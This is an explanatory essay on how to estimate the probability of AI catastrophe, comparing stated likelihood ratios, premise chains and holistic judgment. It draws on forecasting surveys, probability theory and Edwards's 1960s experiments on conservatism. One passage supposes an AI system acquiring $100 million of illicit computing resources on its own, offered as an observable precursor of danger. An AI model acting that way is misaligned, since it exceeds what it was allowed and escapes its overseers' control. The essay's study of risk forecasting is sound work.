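# Explicit likelihood ratios versus holistic judgment in estimating the risk of AI catastrophe

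## Three ways to put a number on AI catastrophe

An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is the probability someone assigns to artificial intelligence wiping out humanity or doing it comparable, permanent harm, usually before a set date such as 2100. People often call this probability p(doom) informally. Estimates vary enormously. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, the median forecast for the same event was 0.12% in a group of sceptics and 20% in a group of people worried about AI.

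Much of a gap like that presumably comes from what people believe about AI, but some of it may come from how they turn their beliefs into a number. A few write down a starting probability and then state how far each piece of evidence should move it. Others break the catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Most weigh everything together and name a figure. Lohn (2026) writes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts without much empirical evidence often fall back on their best guesses. Researchers can study which of these procedures gives the most accurate answers without first settling what AI will do.

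### What counts as a catastrophe

A probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes it covers. For the two medians above, the Forecasting Research Institute defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that world economic output falls below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population falls below 1 million. Either kind of collapse had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but AI systems make every important decision would not qualify, although many people who worry about AI have that sort of outcome in mind. One commenter on the institute's summary thought extinction perhaps five times less probable than "extremely bad outcomes due to AI", and so found the report's emphasis on extinction confusing.

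Changing the definition of catastrophe can change the estimate a lot. When the same participants considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population and very low self-reported well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's 40%. Both the time span and the list of harms grew, so we can't tell which change mattered more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters (generalists selected for high accuracy on short-range questions in earlier tournaments) judged a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. Such an event required a minimum number of deaths, a far lower bar than human extinction.

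Some studies ask separate questions about different outcomes. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who works on these studies, explains that his team asked about "extinction risk" and "catastrophic" risk separately. Estimates from two studies may therefore differ because they measure different outcomes, even if the people who made them agree, and no method of estimation can correct that afterwards.

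### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Dividing the first number by the sum of both converts odds back to a probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning.

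Take a pump in a workshop. One pump in a hundred of this model has a cracked seal, so before anyone inspects it the odds of a crack are 1 to 99. These are the prior odds. A mechanic then notices a damp patch under the pump, a low reading on the pressure gauge, and the fact that the pump runs quietly. Each observation has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the seal is cracked than if it is sound. Some authors call the same quantity a Bayes factor. If 60% of cracked pumps leave a damp patch and only 20% of sound ones do, the ratio is 3. Bayes's rule, in the form that matters here, reads:

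posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds after one observation serve as the prior odds for the next.

| Observation | If cracked | If sound | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of a crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Damp patch | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| Low pressure | 50% | 10% | 5 | 15 to 99 | 13.2% |
| Quiet running | 40% | 80% | 1/2 | 7.5 to 99 | 7.0% |

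Counting pumps shows why the rule works. Among 100,000 pumps, 1,000 have a cracked seal and 99,000 do not. A damp patch appears on 600 of the cracked pumps and 19,800 of the others. Of those, 300 cracked pumps and 1,980 others also have low pressure, and 120 cracked pumps and 1,584 others also run quietly. So 120 of the 1,704 pumps with all three signs are cracked, or 7%.

This result depends heavily on the prior. If the mechanic had started from even odds, the same three observations would have led to odds of 7.5 to 1, or 88%. So two people can agree on every likelihood ratio and still reach very different probabilities. Multiplying the ratios also requires that the ratio of 5 for low pressure hold among pumps that already have a damp patch. If one leak tends to cause both signs, multiplying their separate ratios partly counts the same evidence twice.

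Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, recommends log odds mainly because they give a better feel for the strength of evidence. In base-10 logarithms, the pump calculation is −2.00 + 0.48 + 0.70 − 0.30 = −1.12, which is again odds of 7.5 to 99. A likelihood ratio of 3 always adds 0.48 on this scale. In percentages, the same ratio raises a 1% estimate by about two points and a 50% estimate by twenty-five, which makes equally strong evidence look unequal.

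### Splitting the evidence and splitting the event

The stated-ratio method applies the pump calculation to a harder question. Someone writes down a prior and a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, then combines them using Bayes's rule. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Jack Zlotnick, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), described an early attempt in which the agency's analysts supplied only the ratios, while a machine stored the current odds and updated them. Suppose the hypothesis is that war is imminent, and the latest report is that foreign troops are moving to a border. The analyst asks how likely the deployment would be if war were coming, and how likely if it were not. If it is twice as likely given war, the ratio is 2, and the analyst never has to say how probable war is.

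Zlotnick argued for this division of labour by citing some psychologists' findings that people are better at judging a single piece of evidence than at drawing a conclusion from all the evidence. He added that his argument held only if those findings were valid.

A second argument for the method is that likelihoods are often easier to know than the probability one is after. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with American deaths in the year 2000. About 57% of those who died that year were 75 or older, against 5.6% of those who survived it. Learning that a randomly chosen American was in that age group therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 10, and it raises the probability of death from 0.9% to 8.2%. Anyone with the mortality tables will get the same ratio. The encyclopedia notes that people who disagree about a hypothesis can still agree on the likelihoods when they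 have frequencies like these, or when the hypothesis itself fixes the probability of the data. For AI catastrophe they have neither. There are no data on how other civilisations fared after building advanced AI. Someone who says an experimental result is three times more probable in worlds headed for disaster is still making a judgment, though a narrower one that is easier for others to scrutinise.

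It can be hard to assign a likelihood ratio to evidence that may also affect the outcome. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. He meant the warnings to prevent the shipment, so they were a possible cause of Soviet policy as well as a sign of it. An analyst who treated them only as a sign might raise the odds of a shipment, because such warnings are more likely if missiles are on the way. Zlotnick advised analysts in this position to imagine even odds before the news, judge directly what the odds should be after it, and use that figure as the likelihood ratio. He admitted that this respects the mathematics of Bayes but "does violence to the spirit", because the analyst is again judging the hypothesis instead of the evidence. I expect this problem to come up often with AI.

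A strict new safety law, for example, is more likely to pass if the danger is real, and it may also reduce that danger.

A premise chain splits an event into the steps that would lead to it and multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Suppose the workshop's owner wants to know whether the pump will flood the floor tonight. The seal must be cracked (7%, from the mechanic's calculation), a cracked seal must give way overnight (say 30%), and nobody must notice before morning (50%). The product is about 1%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a related method, conditional trees, in which forecasters draw out the contingencies that a catastrophe depends on. Its purposes include making the supposed causes explicit and slowing the rate at which the probabilities of compound events shrink.

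People easily confuse the two procedures because both break a hard judgment into easier ones and end in multiplication, but they require different skills. With stated ratios, the estimator keeps the hypothesis whole and judges how likely the evidence would be if it were true, such as the chance of this damp patch given a crack. With a premise chain, the estimator judges how likely each stage of the story is to lead to the next. These inputs are ordinary probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so adding a step can only lower the product or leave it unchanged, while a new piece of evidence can move the odds either way. People who state ratios may count overlapping evidence twice, and those who build chains may overlook other routes to the same outcome, such as a burst pipe that floods the floor.

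Support for one procedure is therefore not automatically support for the other. The psychological findings that Zlotnick cited concern items of evidence. Even if they are right, they don't show whether anyone can judge how likely the fourth step of a story about AI is, assuming the first three have happened. The two procedures can also be used together, as in the flood example, where the stated ratios supplied the first number in the chain.

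In holistic judgment, a forecaster estimates a probability without a stated rule for combining the evidence. An experienced mechanic does this after inspecting a pump and listening to it, then saying it has about a one in ten chance of failing. A forecaster may read for weeks, list arguments on both sides and consult base rates before naming a figure, but an outsider cannot recompute that figure from its parts. The other methods also involve holistic judgment, because someone has to supply each likelihood ratio or conditional probability, usually by weighing the evidence and choosing a number.

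Lohn objects to single probabilities, however people reach them. He imagines someone who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, but the die could have anywhere from one to four starred faces. Similarly, a probability of 25% can reflect plentiful evidence on both sides or almost total ignorance, and a policymaker who hears only the number cannot tell which. Lohn wants experts to also say how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it will not. That seems sensible, but it gives no reason to prefer any of the three methods, except perhaps that a written list of ratios lets readers see how much evidence there was.

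### Measuring accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a place where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

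The usual measure of overall accuracy comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome for each possible result and adding up the squares. Suppose the mechanic gives the crack 7%, opens the pump and finds the seal sound:

(0.07 − 0)² + (0.93 − 1)² = 0.0098

If the seal had cracked, the score would have been 1.73. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, and the score for a series of forecasts is the average. Many later authors square only one of the two gaps, which halves every score, so readers need to know which version a study uses. Brier scored ten actual rain forecasts at 0.19. Three of the ten days were wet, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. The score also rewards honesty, because a forecaster who rounds every probability to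 0 or 100% without the skill to justify it will score worse in the long run.

The superforecasters came from tournaments decided by Brier scores. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* recounts that between 2011 and 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence community funded five university groups to predict hundreds of geopolitical outcomes, and the group with the best score won. Members of one group, the Good Judgment Project, were exceptionally well calibrated. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* mentions them alongside weather forecasters, who learn the outcome the next day, and points to the frequency and kind of feedback as an influence on overconfidence.

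The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.01%, their scores are 1.960 and 2.000, though the first thought it a hundred times more probable. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for existential risks, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The two forecasters then get −4.6 and −9.2, and a forecaster who gave the event 0% gets minus infinity.

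A scoring rule can't be applied without an outcome. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so there is no frequency to compare with the forecasts, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check them. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of collapse, survivors would have to wait a million years to confirm that one had occurred. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would also provide little evidence about whose forecast was better. If one person had said 1% and another 20%, that outcome would have had a probability of 99% on the first view and 80% on the second. The likelihood ratio is about 1.24, which is weaker evidence than the damp patch in the mechanic example.

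Researchers therefore use questions with known answers, drawn from laboratory tasks, past cases in intelligence work and science, and tournaments on events a few months or years away. For long-range forecasts, they can check whether a person's probabilities are consistent with one another and, as Karger and colleagues suggest, measure how well good forecasters predict each other's judgments.

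## What probability theory says about splitting up a judgment

### The ratio behind a change of mind

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, reads a worrying report and now says 15%. Their odds have risen from 1:19 to 3:17, a factor of about 3.4. If their probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, they have treated the report's contents as about 3.4 times more probable in worlds headed for catastrophe than in other worlds, whether or not they thought of it that way. Coherent probabilities before and after a piece of evidence always imply a likelihood ratio like this one, so writing it down adds no assumption and lets other people judge whether it is reasonable.

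Working backwards like this can show how strong ordinary evidence is. In an example from the blog post *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule*, a man introduces himself as Mark Xu. Perhaps one person in a million has that name, yet a listener would happily bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says the same. The introduction therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. The post also warns that applying Bayes's rule explicitly may push people towards middling answers, perhaps because a ratio of 2 or 3 feels safer to write down than one in the millions.

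A move from 5% to 15% implies only one likelihood ratio, for the report as a whole. Someone who wants a separate ratio for each of its ten findings has to make ten new judgments and multiply them, and most of the problems arise in doing this.

### Evidence that overlaps

If the prior probability of catastrophe is 1% and five pieces of evidence each have a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying the ratios gives 243, and the probability rises to about 71%. But if the five pieces are news stories that all rely on the same leaked memo, only the first has a ratio of 3. Once it has appeared, the other four are almost as likely to follow whether or not catastrophe is coming, because journalists repeat a good story. If each of those four has a ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.2⁴, or about 6.2, and the probability rises to only about 6%.

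As with the pump, each ratio has to take the earlier evidence as given:

ratio for the second item = P(second | hypothesis and first) ÷ P(second | no hypothesis, but first)

In 1878, the philosopher Charles Peirce proposed the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as a measure of "weight of evidence", and Alan Turing and others later arrived at it independently. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* explains that people can add up these weights without looking back at earlier evidence only if the items of evidence are conditionally independent.

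Even a small doubt about independence can greatly reduce a combined likelihood ratio. The blog *Gravitational Attraction* discusses a calculation by Timothy and Lydia McGrew, who multiplied the ratios for 15 testimonies to a miracle, nearly all of them 1,000, and got 10⁴⁴. Suppose we are 99.95% sure that the witnesses were independent, and that otherwise they all repeated a single story with a ratio of 1,000. If the miracle never happened, the most likely explanation for all 15 testimonies is then a shared story, even though we gave that only a 0.05% chance, so the combined ratio drops to about 2 million.

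Evidence can also overlap without a shared source, because "no catastrophe" covers very different worlds. Suppose that, if there is no catastrophe, AI progress is equally likely to stall or to produce powerful AI that stays under control. Suppose also that each of ten signs of rapid progress has an 80% chance of appearing where AI becomes powerful (including the catastrophe worlds) and a 20% chance where it stalls. Each sign then has a 50% chance of appearing if there is no catastrophe, so its likelihood ratio is 80% to 50%, or 1.6. Multiplying ten of these ratios gives 110, which would raise a 10% estimate to 92%. The correct combined ratio is just under 2, which raises it to only 18%. The ten signs nearly rule out a stall, but they are equally likely whether or not powerful AI stays under control, so further signs of this kind would barely change the estimate.

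Suppose there are at least three hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and also given its negation. Johnson proved in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (1985) that at most one piece of evidence can then change the probability of any particular hypothesis. Independence given the negation is usually the unrealistic assumption. Two instruments with independent errors give independent readings once we know the true value, but if we know only that the value isn't 5, the readings will still tend to agree. Johnson therefore recommended assuming independence given each hypothesis but not given its negation. For AI, this means judging how likely each piece of evidence is under stalled, controlled and catastrophic AI separately. This may also be easier, since the expert in Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference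 Methods*, from 1980s research on expert systems, found likelihood ratios much harder to assess than the conditional probabilities behind them.

Computer programs often perform well even when they ignore overlap. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* notes that a simple classifier that multiplies probabilities as if everything were independent performs well in many domains with strong dependencies. But a classifier only has to rank the right category first, so it is equally correct whether it gives that category 60% or 99%. That difference matters for an estimate of AI risk, because the probability itself has to be accurate.

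### Errors that multiply

Even when the evidence is independent, the ratios are guesses. Suppose someone states eight of them, and each is too high or too low by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the typical total error is 2 to the power √8, or about 7. A person who should have said 10% might then say 44% or 1.5%. If all eight errors go the same way, perhaps because the person is generally alarmed or generally complacent, the total error is a factor of 256, which turns the 10% into 97% or 0.04%.

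Premise chains have the same weakness. In simulations for *Caveats on Bayesian and hidden-Markov models (v2.8)* (2016), when ten probabilities had moderate errors, the error in their product was typically about as large as the true product.

Someone who weighs all eight items at once can also misjudge them, so none of this shows that holistic judgment is better. If their typical error is a factor of 20, splitting up the judgment is still an improvement when it produces an error of a factor of 7. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) worked out how the random error of a split-up estimate depends on the errors in its parts, so it can be compared directly with the error of a holistic estimate. Some ways of splitting are safer than others. Errors tend to shrink when a person estimates the chance of a flood on wet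 nights and on dry nights and then averages the two. Experiments reported in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* found that estimates split into conditional cases beat direct ones, but that is weak support for multiplying eight ratios.

### What the list leaves out

A list of accurate evidence can still mislead if it leaves things out. Suppose the probability of catastrophe starts at 5% and there are ten independent considerations, five that double the odds and five that halve them, so that together they leave the probability unchanged. Someone who lists only the five worrying ones gets a combined likelihood ratio of 32 and ends up at 63%, while someone who lists only the five reassuring ones ends up at 0.2%.

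A partial check on this is that if an observation would raise the odds, its absence must lower them. In the pump example, a damp patch has a ratio of 3, so a dry floor must have a ratio of 40% to 80%, or 1/2. A mechanic who writes down damp patches but never dry floors will diagnose far too many cracked seals. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone worried about AI say they would accept empirical arguments for concern "but only a priori arguments for comfort", and he replies that evidence doesn't work like that.

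The prior is a bigger problem. Repair records supplied it for the pump, but for AI it could come from several sources, such as species extinction rates, the record of earlier technologies, or expert opinion. The choice affects the result as much as it did for the pump. Experts have also presumably seen much of the evidence already, so multiplying their figure by likelihood ratios for that evidence counts it twice.

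A likelihood ratio also leaves out explanations that nobody has thought of. Suppose a mechanic finds a puddle and considers two causes, a cracked seal and a loose bolt, equally likely at first. A cracked seal would produce a puddle of this shape 10% of the time and a loose bolt 1% of the time, so the mechanic is 91% confident in the seal. But there was also an initial 10% chance that an overhead pipe was dripping, which would produce such a puddle half the time. With the pipe included, the probability of a cracked seal falls to 45%, even though the ratio of 10 between the seal and the bolt is still correct.

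Good scientists sometimes overlook a possibility that turns out to matter. Lord Kelvin estimated from heat flow that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew about radioactive heating. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. An estimator can add an entry for "something else", but it's hard to say how probable the evidence would be under an unspecified hypothesis. Holistic judgment doesn't solve this either, although a cautious forecaster may leave some room for surprises without having to describe them.

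### When the argument itself is wrong

The Kelvin and Castle Bravo cases come from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

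Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Someone might estimate a 0.1% risk of AI catastrophe from a chain of premises, think the chain 90% likely to be sound, and put the risk at 5% if it isn't. Their overall estimate is then 0.09% plus 0.5%, or about 0.6%, and most of that comes from the possibility that the chain is wrong.

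Flaws in careful work are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider that put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error per step implies a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the analysis. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean the risk is higher.

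The same correction pulls very high estimates down. If a chain of reasoning gives 99% and is 90% likely to be sound, and the risk would be 50% if it were unsound, the total is 94%. Middling estimates barely move. With the assumptions from the earlier example, 20% becomes 18.5%. The correction therefore matters mostly for extreme estimates, and only if they don't already allow for faulty reasoning. The sceptics with a median of 0.12% may have allowed for their own fallibility, in which case adjusting their estimates again would be a mistake.

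The 5% is the weakest input. It is the estimate to use if the chain fails, so it can't be derived from the chain and has to come from holistic judgment. A second argument can reduce its influence. If two independent chains both give 0.1% and each has a 10% chance of failing, both fail only 1% of the time and the total falls to about 0.15%. Arguments about AI often share assumptions, though, so a second chain will usually help less.

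### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used worries like these to defend weighing many perspectives at once. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he describes sequence thinking as building one model of a decision, making a best guess on each question in it and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking considers several perspectives on the decision, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and limits the weight of each according to how robust it seems. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times more important than another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times more important.

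Karnofsky's main complaint about sequence thinking is that one bad input can ruin the result. The economist Robin Hanson argued for cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, with ten propositions that he thought were each 50% to 80% likely. Multiplying them gives anywhere from 0.1% to 11%. If one of them should have been 0.001%, or if Hanson forgot a condition that improbable, the product is far too high. Karnofsky also thinks that expert opinion often predicts "which way the arguments I haven't thought of yet will point", so it offers some protection against hypotheses left off the list.

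Karnofsky himself points out that this contrast doesn't quite match the one between explicit and holistic methods. Both styles can include calculations and take in the same facts. He also says he is arguing for better decisions, which is different from more accurate beliefs. A cluster thinker can choose a charity without settling how likely space colonisation is, but someone estimating the risk from AI has to name a probability.

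Combining several models into one probability requires a rule, or at least a habit. Suppose two models seem equally good, but one gives 0.1% and the other 30%. If exactly one of them is right, the answer is their average, about 15%. The geometric mean of their odds gives about 2%. Karnofsky used a geometric mean of the models' distributions in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, the formal companion to his post, while Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, preferred to weight models by how likely each is to be correct. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, thought that when two confident models disagree sharply, one is probably badly wrong and the truth is unlikely to lie in between. A forecaster who weighs everything silently also has to combine the models somehow, but nobody else can see how.

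The basic reply to Karnofsky is that others can't check weights that nobody has stated. Helen Toner commented that a cluster thinker who loses one argument and produces another looks a lot like someone rationalising. Beckstead had the same worry about himself, since a person with ten arguments can always say that nine remain. Karnofsky agreed that cluster thinking and rationalising are often hard to tell apart, and said he had mistaken each for the other. He also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it makes assumptions visible and produces new ideas, and he prefers cluster thinking mainly for the final choice. But he doubts that sequence thinking is much less biased, because people still have to guess the important inputs and can often reach whatever conclusion they want. That seems right for AI risk, though critics can at least use a written list to see where to look for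 motivated guesses.

### Changes of mind that people can predict

Probability theory also provides a test for any method, including holistic judgment. Before looking for a damp patch, the mechanic gives the crack a 1% probability. The chance of finding a patch is 20.4%, which would raise the estimate to 2.9%, and the chance of a dry floor is 79.6%, which would lower it to 0.5%. The average of these two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, is 1%. This holds for any evidence, because the present probability is the weighted average of the probabilities that the possible observations would lead to. Someone who expects their estimate to be higher on average next year should therefore raise it now.

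Carlsmith thinks many people break this rule when they think about AI. They get more worried with each new model, although they expected AI to improve all along. In 2023 he imagined someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6 would be "scary smart". Their probability of doom would be 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. Their estimate should already be 42%, but if they go by their gut while the danger still feels distant, they may say 10%.

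He admits to a similar mistake. In a 2021 report he multiplied the probabilities of six premises and put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He had also given sufficiently advanced AI a 65% chance of arriving by then, which implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

The rule also limits large increases. A probability can have at most a 1 in x chance of ever growing x-fold, because otherwise that outcome alone would push the average above today's figure. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of their estimate ever reaching 10%. Likewise, a pessimist at 99.99% should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

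The likely direction of a change in a risk estimate can be predictable. Carlsmith, crediting Katja Grace, describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the passenger's risk is 8%. Most likely, no sign will appear saying that the river is safe, and the risk will rise to 10%. If the sign does appear, the risk will fall to zero. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe can similarly expect to become somewhat more worried, but a jump to 50% would need another explanation.

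Expecting to be more afraid later isn't always a good reason to raise an estimate now. People who are afraid of flying know they will feel in more danger on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash beforehand. Carlsmith trusts his future self more than that about AI, though he calls this a judgment call. He also warns against keeping an old estimate just to be consistent, since it may have been wrong. The test also can't show who is right, because one person could stay at 0.1% for decades and another at 40%, and both could be coherent.

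### Whether evidence must bring people together

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an online essay from February 2026, argues that people with different priors need not come to agree about AI as they see more evidence, though Bayesians often reply that enough evidence will bring agreement. The essay calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks all give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits bear directly on it. The essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not, for two reasons to do with evidence and one to do with definitions.

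First, a framework that predicts doom and one that predicts safety may both fit everything that has happened so far. The likelihood ratio between them is then close to 1, so people stay near their priors. Second, the same event can push people in opposite directions. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, one person may see evidence that capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, while another sees a warning that will bring regulation in time. More such evidence may never bring them closer. The essay supports this with a theorem that if the evidence can't separate the high-risk models from the low-risk ones, and two frameworks start with sufficiently different priors, their overall estimates stay far apart.

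The essay goes on to claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would never wash out the priors, but whether the theorem's condition holds depends on what the frightening hypothesis predicts. If it gives a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, a thousand safe years have a probability of about 1 in 23,000, and observing them would be overwhelming evidence against it. Safe years would leave a hypothesis's probability unchanged only if it put all the danger beyond some threshold AI hasn't reached. Some worries about AI take that form, but others involve predictions that people can test sooner, such as predictions about whether training reliably produces the goals developers intended. Proponents of each framework have to specify what it predicts before anyone can conclude that the likelihood ratio is 1.

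Opposite reactions to the same event are an obstacle, but they can also show what the disagreement is about. If the two people reading about security flaws write down their likelihood ratios, they will at least find out that they disagree on whether a scare leads to effective regulation. They can then watch what governments do after the next scare.

The argument about definitions is a fair criticism of vague questions, such as those about the "permanent loss of humanity's potential". No finite stretch of history can confirm that a loss is permanent, so any workable definition will misclassify some futures, and people with different frameworks may choose different definitions. The argument applies much less to human extinction by 2100, which will either have happened by then or not.

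The essay therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its claim that a precise percentage measures only a person's worldview. Evidence may leave reasonable people far apart for a long time, and an estimate is more informative if it comes with the priors that would change it. The essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an observable precursor, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself, and on which way it should move their estimates. This is in effect the stated-ratio method, because the two sides agree at least on whether the ratio is above or below one before either knows the result.

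## Laboratory experiments on stating likelihood ratios

Zlotnick's case for the stated-ratio method assumed that people judge single pieces of evidence better than all the evidence together. Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, set out to test this in the 1960s. The CIA's analysts worked on real questions, but Edwards could give several groups the same evidence and compare their answers. His experiments are still the most direct laboratory test of the method.

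### Poker chips and conservatism

Edwards started from how people update without help. In the simplest experiments, participants knew that a bag held either mostly red or mostly blue poker chips, and that both were equally likely. An experimenter drew chips at random, put each one back, and asked after every draw how probable it was that the bag was mostly blue. If the two kinds of bag are 70% and 30% blue, each blue chip has a likelihood ratio of 70 to 30, or about 2.3, and each red chip cancels a blue one. If the draws include three more blue chips than red, the right answer is 93%.

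Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people usually changed their estimates less than Bayes's rule requires, an error known as conservatism. Based on one group's average, a participant in the example above would have said about 79%. Edwards (1966) wrote in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, his final report to the US Air Force, that even 25 more blue chips than red brought people's estimates only to between 80 and 90%, though that is enough evidence to take an even chance past 99.99%.

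In *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference* (Phillips, Hays and Edwards, 1966), participants watched dots appear on a simulated radar screen and estimated the probabilities of four possible explanations. Displays showed the prior probabilities and how likely a dot was to fall in each of twelve sectors under each explanation, so participants had only to combine the numbers. Their estimates were still too moderate. When the correct answer was 95% they said 50 to 75%, and when it was 1% they might say 15%. Edwards concluded that people should judge the evidence and a computer should combine their judgments.

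### The war simulation

Such a system would be most useful where nobody can calculate the likelihoods, so Edwards built a large simulation of a military intelligence centre, set in an imagined 1975 with six world powers and a 50-page history of the preceding decade. He recruited 75 students and kept the 36 who did best in a hard exam on this world and its warning systems. The 34 who finished the experiment worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from a missile-warning radar, an intelligence service and reconnaissance satellites. In one typical report, agents who had studied Soviet parachute factories and boot shops estimated that paratroop units had grown by about 20% in eight months.

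Participants compared each of five possible wars with peace, starting from odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace. Eight people stated five likelihood ratios for every report, and a computer multiplied them. Ten others gave their current odds after each report, and six gave their current probabilities. The remaining ten named a fair price for an insurance policy that would pay 100 if the war broke out. Edwards meant this task to resemble the way commanders already worked.

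He had first planned to ask for the probability of each report under each hypothesis. Six of the experimenters tried this and found it impossible, because irrelevant detail dominated the answer. A report that a diplomatic cake was decorated with candied edelweiss is less probable than a report that it was decorated with candied flowers, whether or not war is coming. This detail cancels out in a likelihood ratio. Heckerman's expert, however, found ratios harder to estimate than the probabilities that make them up, perhaps because he was judging a fixed list of findings instead of free-form news, which most evidence about AI resembles.

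Participants needed some teaching even when they only had to judge ratios. For example, if Russian troops had crossed the border of the United Arab Republic and the question was whether Russia and China would attack North America, the participant had to ignore the obvious third possibility of some other conflict and ask only whether the crossing was more likely given an attack on North America or given peace. One of the five hypotheses was "some other major conflict", and here the ratio depended on which conflicts seemed likely within that category. A report that fits one of them perfectly is only weak evidence for the category if that conflict is very improbable. Edwards recalled that this took a lot of explaining.

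The table shows how the groups compared, using lines that Edwards fitted to their final odds of war against peace.

| What participants reported | Strong case for war | Balanced case | Strong case for peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios, combined by computer | 99 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 99 |
| Running odds | 4.0 to 1 | 1 to 1.7 | 1 to 11.9 |
| Running probabilities | 4.6 to 1 | 1 to 1.3 | 1 to 7.7 |
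| Insurance prices | 1.9 to 1 | 1 to 1.9 | 1 to 6.6 |

Evidence that took the computer to 99% for war took the other groups to only 80%, 82% and 66%. These groups agreed with the ratio group about which way the evidence pointed, and their final log odds correlated with its log odds at between 0.86 and 0.90. But the log odds of the running-odds group, the closest of the three, moved only 0.42 times as far. The published version, *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968), gives the odds as 99 to 1 for the computer's system and 4.5 to 1 for the next best.

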